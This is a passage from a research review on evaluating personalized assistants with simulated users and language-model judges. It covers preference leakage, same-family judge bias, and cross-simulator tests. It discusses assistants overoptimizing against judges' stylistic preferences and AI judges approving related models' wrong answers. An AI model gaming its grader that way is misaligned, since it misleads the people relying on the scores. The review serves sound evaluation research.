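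The paper also has a test set labeled "real-world", for which 99 people edited the user's side of machine-generated conversations to fit assigned profiles. The gains were similar, at 1.6 to 1.9 points, but GPT-5.2 was again the judge and the preferences still came from the profiles. Other human ratings in the paper concern the quality of the data. Raters scored the fit between profile and message at 4.5 out of 5, and the plausibility of the typos and ambiguities added for realism at 4.9.

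### What the other human checks measure

PersonaLens uses the demographics of PRISM's participants and has a language model invent their tastes, including favorite songs. Three annotators read 100 of the resulting dialogues and scored them with the same guidelines as the judge. On personalization, which Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark to assess, the judge's average kappa with the annotators was 0.52, the lowest of the six measures, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.75. Claude 3 Sonnet played the user and was also one of the assistants tested, but it gained no visible advantage, scoring 2.13 out of 4 for personalization on single-domain tasks, against 2.21 for Llama 3.1 70B.

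For RealPref, Guo and colleagues had people score 100 answers with the same rubric as Claude Sonnet 4, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. They also found that a model given none of the conversation history answered 56% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Often the right option was the odd one out, such as a dance event among three gym routines. The researchers therefore recommend open-ended questions as the main test.

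High agreement on a rubric doesn't show that the rubric reflects what users want. RealPref gives an answer the lowest mark for "preference awareness" unless it mentions or reflects the user's preference, and full marks only if it centers on that preference throughout. PERSONA's instructions, by contrast, forbid the rewrite from referring to the persona's preferences or attributes at all. Researchers wrote both rules. A model trained on PERSONA's rewrites could lose marks in RealPref for leaving preferences unmentioned, even though some users would appreciate the omission. Dorota, who wants a quick answer, might well be one of them.

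Simulator error is less likely to affect a RealPref verdict that depends on a stated preference than one that requires the judge to guess what someone would enjoy. If a user has said they avoid modern hotels and the assistant recommends only modern hotels, the answer is wrong whoever judges it. Guo and colleagues accordingly describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic, not a full simulation of real users.

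PersonaChatBench takes a similar approach, because the judge counts a need only after the simulated user has expressed it. Deng and colleagues ran 20 assistants on 806 tasks in six fields, with GPT-6 Luna as the main grader. Luna also checked whether the other language model, which played the users, stayed in character and kept to the facts of the case. An average of 95.7% of conversations passed in the five fields with an overall verdict. The researchers say that studies with human participants would help show how the scores relate to users' experience.

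OpenAI models took the top four places for meeting users' needs, with Luna fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 led on task performance, where Luna came 18th. OpenAI's models may be better at responding to requests, or Luna may grade them too generously, and we can't tell which from these rankings. Regrading the same conversations with a judge from another company would help, because the assistants' behavior would stay the same.

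### The case for testing only on simulated users

Castricato and colleagues cite repeatability as one reason to use simulators, but a test is repeatable only if its simulator stays the same. Zollo and colleagues avoided GPT-4 partly because its behavior drifts over time and outsiders can't inspect it. Anyone can store their ten reward models and rerun them years later, whereas rerunning PERSONA's original test depends on OpenAI keeping the same version of GPT-4 available.

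The cost argument is stronger for training than for testing. At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per human label, 317,200 labels would cost more than $300,000. A test needs far fewer labels, since 1,000 independent comparisons give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. At one to ten dollars each, they would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Testing personalization costs more because each person must first provide a history, but cost is still a weak reason for having no human judgments at all.

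Simulators also make some experiments possible that would be hard or impossible with people. Zollo and colleagues generated histories for 10,000 simulated users to study how an assistant might learn from similar users. Deng and colleagues presented the same medical case through an informed, talkative patient and through a private, hurried one. All 20 assistants covered more of the necessary questions with the talkative patient, by about 7 points on average. A similar effect is plausible with real patients, because an assistant can follow up on more when it hears more. But the study can't show how large the gap would be with real patients, because the researchers decided how reticent the hurried patient would be.

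Castricato and colleagues argue for training and testing on one fixed distribution, which is ordinary practice in machine learning. Engineers who train a spam filter on a company's email test it on other email from that company, so that a poor result reflects a flaw in the filter rather than a change in the data. The filter will also handle that company's email in use, whereas PERSONA's distribution consists of GPT-4's judgments on behalf of 1,586 invented Americans, whom no deployed model will serve. The argument therefore holds for testing whether a method can learn a consistent set of preferences from 100 examples, but not for testing whether the resulting model suits people.

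It also leaves open which people the distribution should represent, and researchers often don't specify this. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2023 and April 2025, that used synthetic personas with language models. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", 8% an occupational group and 5% a healthcare group. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and about half mentioned no sociodemographic attributes in the main text. The review covers many kinds of persona studies, including some with fictional characters, so these rates are not specific to personalization benchmarks.

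PERSONA, which is in the review's sample, does better than most on this point. It names the US as its population and compares its personas' demographics with census data. But matching the census on age and income only ensures that there are the right number of 73-year-olds among the personas, and their preferences about chatbot responses still come from GPT-4.

Zollo and colleagues make the most careful case for a simulated benchmark, without claiming that their users are faithful copies of people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that drove progress in computer vision. They note that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but methods that got better at it also got better at useful tasks.

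The comparison's weak point is the source of the labels. People labeled ImageNet by looking at photographs of real dogs, and researchers could confirm the wider progress on other, separately labeled collections. PersonalLLM's labels come from reward models, and a second benchmark with simulated users could repeat their errors. The analogy amounts to predicting that the methods that rank highest with simulated users will also rank highest with real ones. AlpacaFarm's results support such a prediction for a crowd's average tastes. For individual tastes, the evidence has to come from real users, either through benchmarks built on their choices or through studies such as FSPO, which trained a model on simulated preferences and then tested it with real people.

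## Experiments in which the judge is related to the source of the training data

A benchmark's list of models shows where its training data and verdicts come from the same source, but not how much that adds to a score. To measure this, researchers have two judges score the same answers, one related to the source of the training data and one unrelated. Since the answers are the same, any difference in the scores must come from the judges.

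### The preference leakage experiment

The fullest test of this kind is the preference leakage study by Li and colleagues. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from a public collection. They then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each of the three sets of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because a finished chat model may already have learned from another company's model.

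The resulting "students" then competed in pairs on 1,305 questions from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. When GPT-4o's student met Gemini's student, both GPT-4o and Gemini judged the match. The preference leakage score compares their verdicts. For teachers A and B it is

score = ½ × [(W_A − M_A) / M_A + (W_B − M_B) / M_B]

W_A is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. W_B and M_B are the same quantities for judge B and its student.

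Suppose judge A gives its own student 60% of the wins and judge B gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and judge A's figure is 10 points above it, or 20% of the average. With no ties, judge B gives its own student 60% and judge A gives that student 40%, so the other half of the formula also comes to 20%, and the score is 20%.

That is also the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, 60 minus 40. The score equals this gap exactly when the students are evenly matched overall, and nearly equals it otherwise. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same Mistral student 36.8%. The gap is 18.3 points and the score is 18.4%. The score therefore measures how far two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but not how much of the error comes from each judge.

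| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks, and the Claude rows come from a follow-up experiment. Every pair that includes Gemini shows a clear effect, but Llama's other pairs don't. Training on a judge's text therefore doesn't guarantee a measurable advantage with that judge. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy.

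A score near zero is also what we would see if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overrated the same things.

The exact percentages are less stable than the pattern, and they changed when the researchers reworded the judges' instructions. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and Llama rose from −1.5% to 4.5%.

### How the preference gets through

Li and colleagues ran their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They first kept the training set at 30,000 examples but took only 10% to 70% of them from the teacher. People or a mixture of models wrote the rest. The score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

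The preference also persists when the training data comes through another model. The researchers trained a Mistral model on a judge's text, had that model write new training data, and trained a fresh student on the result. The score was 19.3% when the two rounds used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones, close to the 23.6% for direct training. If developers save money by training a small simulator on a large model's output and then use the large model as the judge, the evaluation is nearly as circular as if the large model had written the training data.

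The training method makes a large difference. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, instead of training on them, gave −2.7%. The DPO version scored 5.2%. In that version, the student had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples, and the teacher only chose between pairs of answers.

That last arrangement is the closest to personalization, where the simulator usually labels pairs, so 5.2% is a better estimate than 23.6% of the effect labels alone might have. But the 5.2% figure comes from one pair of teachers and one round of training, and a developer who keeps optimizing against a simulator may increase it. The figure doesn't cover PERSONA, where GPT-4 also wrote the answers.

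The student seems to pick up mostly surface features. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before judging, keeping the content but removing the style. For GPT-4o and a newer Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the same treatments lowered the score much less, and it never fell below 14.5%.

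The judges don't seem to recognize their own students' answers. When asked to pick out their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. A small text classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers an answer's student had learned from was right 82% of the time. The answers therefore contain traces of the teacher, and the judges respond to these traces without being able to identify them, which may be why telling a judge to be impartial had no effect.

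### Questions of taste

Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by type and found the least leakage in mathematics and more in writing and programming, where several answers can be good. They also sorted the judges' reasons for their verdicts and found less leakage for completeness than for reasons like fairness.

We should expect this if the judge's taste matters only where the facts don't settle which answer is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows that the facts can leave a lot unsettled. When two language model judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the answers' attributes, such as which one was more specific. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about working out at home because they weighed the same differences differently. All 19 found the second reply more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

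A persona is supposed to supply those weights, but it never supplies all of them. Dorota's page specifies that she wants the answer in the first line, but not whether she would then prefer one specific tip or an explanation that makes sense of the problem. The simulator has to choose anyway, and it will probably choose as it does for everyone. A circular test then rewards that weighting as if it were Dorota's.

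This is still an inference, because none of the student models in the leakage experiments had a user to adapt to. A judge given a detailed persona might rely less on its own preferences than one given a general instruction to pick the better answer, but none of these studies tested that.

### Which judge is right?

The preference leakage score does not include human judgments, so when GPT-4o gives a student 55.1% and Gemini gives it 36.8%, the true figure could be either of those, between them, or outside that range.

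Li and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority vote, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. This ordering is rough, because a win rate over 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

They also collected comparisons that people had already labeled, each including an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer, and subtracted how often it wrongly chose the other one. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step, and 18.7 when the text was paraphrased. The only correction that made a large difference estimated the bias for each kind of comparison from a held-out set of similar ones, which reduced the figure to 7.3.

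The relationship may not account for all of the 17.8. Even an unrelated judge would overrate Vicuna if it preferred long, tidy answers and Vicuna's answers were long and tidy. Having an unrelated judge rate the same comparisons would have separated the two explanations.

The effect looks small on public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, where people vote, and ranked the judge itself one place higher.

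### Other evidence that judges favor their relatives

A judge can favor a related model without any leak through training data, but this bias is hard to separate from differences in answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge each other's answers in every combination, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Qwen's answers were the best in the panel and Yi's the worst, so every judge favored Qwen's. This distorts the simplest measure of bias, which is how much more a judge supports its own family's model than the other candidates. By that measure, Qwen appeared badly biased, at 16 points, and Yi appeared unbiased.

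The better comparison holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge, as the preference leakage score does. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. A related judge therefore added 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The average gain was 6.7 points. On a subset with human labels, accounting for the human verdicts did not shrink the effect.

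Familiarity seems to explain much of the same-family effect. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment of a relative's answer as to one in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues added this to their statistical model, the effect fell by 61%. They treat this result as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity causes the effect. If familiarity is the cause, training on a simulator's text would produce the same advantage, since it teaches a model to write text to which the simulator assigns high probability.

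A judge's scores may depend more on how similarly it and the model behave than on whether the same company made both. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), every judge tested tended to give higher scores to models that behaved more like it.

There are exceptions. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether models play down their makers' controversies, tested whether judges favored their own company and found no significant case among seven companies.

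The closest recent study to a replication of preference leakage also found no effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 examples of coaching for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the results. If Claude favored models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. For correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the judges rose by 0.109 for one model and fell by 0.053 for the other. None of the seven measures moved in the predicted direction for both models.

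This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems. Even the smallest training set came entirely from Claude, so if 1,000 examples are enough to pass on Claude's style, the favoritism would be present at every size and comparing sizes would not reveal it. Without expert grades, the study also can't show which judge was more accurate.

### Rescoring with a judge from another family

The usual defense against this is to score the answers again with a judge from a different family, which catches some failures. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against small Qwen judges, and all of the models eventually earned very high scores from the judge they trained with. The same models were then scored by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from another company. Its scores had fallen very low for the models trained against judges that don't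 reason before answering.

The defense depends on knowing which models are related. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models without labeled data, requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the model it scores. This prevents a model from grading another model from the same company. But the effect in the leakage experiments appeared after Mistral 7B was trained on text from GPT-4o, which comes from a different vendor. The rule therefore also has to cover the source of the training data, which vendors often don't disclose. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

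In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) condensed the public posts of Bluesky users into short profiles, had GPT-OSS-120B write answers to suit them, and trained five smaller models on those answers. Given a profile, GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained models' answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The score of one of the five, Gemma 3 4B, rose from 6.64 to 7.46 with these profiles but fell to 6.22 with invented ones.

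The researchers then had Qwen3-235B rescore the answers. Over 10,000 judgments, the two judges' rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.945, where 1 means the same order. Their scores for single answers had a correlation of 0.81, and one judge's scores were about a point lower throughout. So the ranking isn't specific to GPT-OSS-120B, but this doesn't show that users would agree with it.

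Neither correlation depends on the size of the gains. Both would be the same if every difference between models were half as large in Qwen's scores. The rank correlation can also be high even if many closely scored models switch places. In a ranking of 15 models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on still gives a rank correlation of 0.975. Some of the differences that matter here are tiny, such as Olmo 3 7B's scores of 7.71 with the real profiles and 7.67 with the invented ones.

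GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training answers for both kinds of profile, so any bias it has as a judge toward its own style should largely cancel when we compare models trained on each kind, but it doesn't cancel when we compare those models with untrained ones. Qwen3-235B is related to three of the five models, though that should matter less when it compares two versions of the same model.

Nine computer science graduate students also compared pairs of answers, and the original judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time. Like the crowdworkers who checked PERSONA, they were judging on behalf of the people in the profiles. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) cautions more generally that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide its particular habits. If the judge favors the same style in all of the 10% of cases where it disagrees with the students, training will push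 the model toward that style.

The study also tested the models against real people's recorded preferences, with mixed results. When Li, Zhong and Kamalloo had the models predict whether someone would like a film, a book or a news story, the real profiles did better than the invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. For music, the real profiles did better with two of the five models, and for choices from PRISM, the collection of personal ratings, with only one. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, they had done better with all five. The researchers attribute the PRISM result to converting their profiles into fixed categories, which lost much of the detail. Because predicting a choice is a different task from writing an answer, these tests cannot show whether users would prefer the answers that the judges scored highly.

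Using a judge from a different model family removes little of the shared error. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families (0.44 against 0.39). The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. The full panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered this to 1.9. The result was similar, at 2.0, on a task of choosing the better of two answers. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

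Together with the results on favoritism, this suggests that using a judge from another family should remove most of the advantage that comes from the judge being related to the source of the training data. That advantage is several points in Awuni's panel and more than 20 in the worst of the leakage experiments. A judge from another family can't reveal errors that both judges share, and no comparison of simulators can isolate the part of a reported gain that comes from those errors.

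Developers can choose the second judge by measuring how often it shares failures with other models, which is a better guide than who made it. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families on questions with known answers and looked for pairs that failed together more often than the questions' difficulty explained. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is less likely to be chance. Judges that shared more failures with a model were also more likely to approve its wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Giving less weight to judges with more shared failures raised a panel's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

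Two models that make different mistakes on exam questions may still have similar preferences, and there is no answer key for checking this. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) keeps its training and test judges strictly separate, using Llama 3 and Yi 1.5. It calls the setup "leakage-free" but acknowledges that the term applies only to the experiment, since both models probably learned from much of the same web text and share its assumptions about people.

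## Experiments that change the simulated user between training and test

When researchers replace only the judge, both judges read the same answers. But many assistants now learn by talking with a simulated user for several turns, and that user's messages determine which situations the assistant practices. If the simulated user always states every requirement up front, the assistant gets no practice with people who leave things out. To check whether an assistant depends on its training simulator in this way, researchers can run a cross-simulator test, in which they train the assistant with one simulated user and test it with another. In a matched test, they use the same simulator for both.

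### Early results from restaurant search

Developers of spoken dialogue systems, which help callers with tasks like finding a restaurant, faced this problem long before large language models. Their systems learned by trial and error over thousands of conversations, too many to hold with people, so the developers built simulated callers. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) traces the cross-simulator test to a 2005 paper by Jost Schatzmann and colleagues. According to the 2018 paper, Schatzmann and colleagues showed that a strategy learned with a good simulator still works with poor ones. If a strategy works with many simulators, that therefore counts in favor of the simulator it was trained on.

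Kreyssig and colleagues compared two simulated callers. One followed handwritten rules and worked through a list of things it still had to say. The other was a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues between people and a restaurant system. The researchers trained five systems with each caller and tested every system with both callers. A dialogue succeeded if the system met the caller's requirements and answered all the caller's questions.

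| Trained with | Success with the rule-based caller | Success with the neural caller |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based caller | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural caller | 94.0% | 96.6% |

A developer who had only the rule-based caller would have reported a nearly perfect system.

The differences were much smaller with people. Crowdworkers held 250 dialogues with each of four systems. The two trained with the neural caller succeeded 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, and the two trained with the rule-based caller succeeded 90.0% and 88.5% of the time. The system that reached 90.0% with people had reached only 71.5% with the neural caller, 26.5 points behind the best neural-trained system. With people, it was 1.8 points behind that same system. So the cross-simulator test put the two kinds of training in the right order but greatly exaggerated the difference. Part of the reason may be that the crowdworkers' tasks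 were all achievable, while the simulated callers sometimes asked for restaurants that didn't exist. Chance could also explain the differences with people, since each success rate has a standard error of nearly two points.

Kreyssig and colleagues also saw signs of overoptimization. When they extended training with the neural caller from 1,000 dialogues to 4,000, average success with that caller rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, while success with the rule-based caller fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. The fall occurred in all five systems, and testing only with the neural caller would have missed it.

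In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) ran 200 dialogues between each of six simulators and each of six systems on a similar task. Three simulators followed handwritten rules and three had learned from data. The simulators within each group differed in how they produced sentences. The researchers then had 100 crowdworkers try each system and report whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half.

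| System's training simulator | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 98% | 79% | 81% |
| Rules, retrieved human sentences | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Learned, template sentences | 99% | 54% | 78% |
| Learned, retrieved human sentences | 94% | 50% | 82% |
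| Learned, all in one network | 77% | 40% | 61% |

The matched scores were the highest for only three of the six simulators, although Shi and colleagues describe them as usually the highest. With each of the other three, a system trained with a different simulator did better.

The matched scores barely predict which system people found most useful. The system with the best human result had the second-lowest matched score, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.09. Average success with the other five simulators predicts the human ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.83. Six systems are too few to estimate either correlation well. The average is also, again, a poor estimate of the actual success rate with people, since two of the systems trained with learned simulators succeeded about half the time with other simulators and around 80% of the time with people.

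The learned simulators seem to have been too narrow. The rule-based simulators had a rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, which the learned ones lacked, so systems trained with the learned simulators had less practice at answering that question. Reading the simulated dialogues would not have revealed this problem. Ten volunteers who read them gave their highest overall rating, 4.74, to the learned simulator with template sentences, and 3.74 to the rule-based one used to train the best system.

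In both studies, success meant completing a booking or a search, which a program can check. Any inflation in the matched scores therefore came from how the simulators behaved. A program can't check open-ended help this way, so a judge has to score the conversation, and the judge's errors also affect the scores.

### Four training simulators for one assistant

Suh and colleagues found that participants chose an assistant trained with a simulated user no more often than the untrained one. They had also run a larger experiment that varied only the training simulator. Every assistant started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the same two judge models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, scored each training conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The judges were given the user's goal, such as making a text more concise, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages. Each training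 run used around 100,000 simulated conversations.

All four simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-player was instructed to act like a human user with a given goal, which is the most common design. The second role-player did the same but opened each conversation with a real person's message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's chat models. The third also drew a behavior at random, such as impatience or frequent typos. The fourth was fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations to write what a person would type next, and it also opened with real messages.

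The researchers then paired every assistant with all four simulators and with a fifth, which they had fine-tuned on a separate set of newer WildChat conversations and had not used to train the assistants. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulator at test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with role-player and real openings | Trained with role-player and varied behavior | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
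|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, varied behavior | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants are within 1.1 points of each other when the basic role-player is the test user, but they are spread over 9.8 points when the second fine-tuned simulator is. A cooperative test user hides differences that a more demanding one brings out. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the assistant trained with that simulator and the one trained on real openings widened with each turn. The gap stayed about the same when the role-player played the user.

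The matched scores are in the wrong order, with the assistant trained on the least realistic simulator scoring highest. From the basic role-player to the fine-tuned simulator, the scores are 88.5, 86.8, 83.8 and 82.5. Suh and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different simulators, because cooperative simulators give the assistant higher scores. But readers make that same comparison when they compare two papers that each report only a matched test.

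The order reverses on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real WildChat conversations that the simulators and assistants had not trained on. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three models not used in the training (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) vote on whether it meets each item on a checklist. The four trained assistants had win rates of 55.4%, 59.9%, 61.3% and 68.4% against the untrained one, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest. The order was the same with an even smaller starting model.

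In the human study, participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants and chose one to continue the conversation from. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and beat the one trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the basic role-player had been roughly even with the untrained one, winning 50.6% of the time.

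The fine-tuned simulator therefore has a real advantage for these tasks, but two features of the study may make it look larger than it would be elsewhere. First, WildBench and the simulator both draw on people who used the same website, which could be one reason the win rate was higher on WildBench than with participants recruited separately. Second, the choice of simulator mattered most for writing. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items for creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, but the two did not differ significantly on math and coding.

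It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from simulation. As a control, Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulated user. It was trained to write the next reply in recorded WildChat conversations, and the same two judges scored its replies. On WildBench it was about even with the fine-tuned simulator's assistant, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. The control had an advantage there because WildBench also asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation. In simulated conversations, it was 0.9 to 2.2 points behind. The researchers didn't include it in the human study. Both successful methods used a large supply of real messages, whereas making the role-player bigger brought no significant improvement.

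### A new user with the same judges

People did not prefer the assistant trained with the basic role-player to the untrained one, even though its scores also rose with two fine-tuned simulators that were not used in its training. With the first, its score rose from 60.9 to 72.9, a gain of 12 points, and with the second it gained 11.9. Based on these scores, a developer could reasonably report that 60% of the matched gain remained when the assistant was tested with a new and more realistic user.

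This is probably because the judges had not changed. Suh and colleagues call these figures test rewards and refer back to the 0-to-10 scores from training, so the two training judges appear to have produced them. This isn't certain, because the paper's appendix says in general terms that training and testing used different judges, which is certainly true of WildBench.

In this design, the simulator only writes the user's messages, and the same judges apparently supply the verdicts in both training and test. The evaluation is therefore circular through its judges, whoever plays the user. The simulator error in the measured gain has two parts:

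reported gain = real gain + error from the user's messages + error from the judges' scores

The first error changes with the simulated user and the second with the judge. The results for the basic role-player's assistant show the effect of making the test less like the training setup.

| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Who gives the verdict | Result against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
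| Matched | Basic role-player | Training judges | 88.5 against 68.5 |
| Cross-simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | Apparently the training judges | 72.9 against 60.9 |
| WildBench | Real users, recorded earlier | Three other models | 55.4% win rate |
| Human study | Participants | Participants | 50.6% win rate |

Scores and win rates are on different scales, but the human study allows a rough comparison. With the fine-tuned simulator at test, the two trained assistants in the study were 9.6 points apart, and people chose the higher-scoring one 57.3% of the time. The gap between the untrained assistant and the assistant trained with the basic role-player was 12 points, but the win rate was only 50.6%. If each point mattered equally to people across the scale, the larger gap should have produced the stronger preference. So a good part of those 12 points probably reflects something that raises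 the judges' scores but doesn't matter to people. The participants' comments suggest what it might be. They liked the complete drafts and clean structure from the basic role-player's assistant, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

Other explanations are possible. The simulated conversations covered many kinds of requests, while the human study covered only writing. Participants compared single replies, whereas the judges scored whole conversations. The human result is also consistent with a modest improvement. Having WildBench's three judges rescore the simulated conversations would help because only the judges would change. If the 12 points mostly disappeared, the training judges would be the main cause.

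### Nine unfamiliar users

Two papers from October 2026 ran cross-simulator tests on agents, meaning assistants that use tools to complete a task for the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) first compares simulated users with real ones. An agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users on τ-bench, a benchmark that combines conversation with tool use. When three leading commercial models played the user, the same agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time. These three success rates were within two points of each other but about 20 points too high, so a developer who trained with one simulator and tested with another could easily have mistaken their agreement for accuracy. Small models without special training instead made the tasks about 15 points harder than people did.

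Phan and colleagues built their own simulator, MIMESIS, to be less cooperative. They trained it on millions of messages from human conversations and on 2,155 conversations whose participants had reported what they were thinking. They then trained it to show 13 awkward behaviors at suitable moments, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements after work has begun.

To test MIMESIS as a training partner, the researchers trained one copy of an agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users on eight kinds of task. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training with GPT-5.5 also improved performance with new users, but by less. With GPT-5.6 as the user, for example,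 the untrained agent scored 19.4, the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.9, and the one trained with MIMESIS scored 31.1.

The nine simulators are not all independent checks. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to work out the 13 behaviors, and GPT-5.6 is also one of the test users. Another test user, Osim-8B, seems to come from OdysSim, a project whose data and training tasks also went into MIMESIS. The leads with these two were 4.3 and 3.6 points, close to the 3.7 with the unrelated Kimi K3, so these connections don't seem to explain the result. On a persuasion task, every agent scored zero with Claude Opus 5 because of the simulator's refusals, so those scores don't reflect the agents' ability.

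The design also leaves both training simulators out of the test, so we can't see how much testing either agent on the simulator it trained with would have inflated its score. The comparison of the trained agents relies on simulated users. The τ-bench result with real people is for an agent that had not trained with MIMESIS, so it supports the case for better simulators but doesn't show that the agents trained with MIMESIS would serve people better.

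### When training with the test user does not help

Training and testing an agent on the same simulated user doesn't always give it an advantage. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept one simulator but made its replies harder to understand. In some conditions, each sentence had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by an "inaudible" marker before it reached the agent. The simulator had no information about which sentences the agent had missed. The researchers trained agents under each condition and tested every agent under all the conditions, using shopping and booking tasks with a definite outcome.

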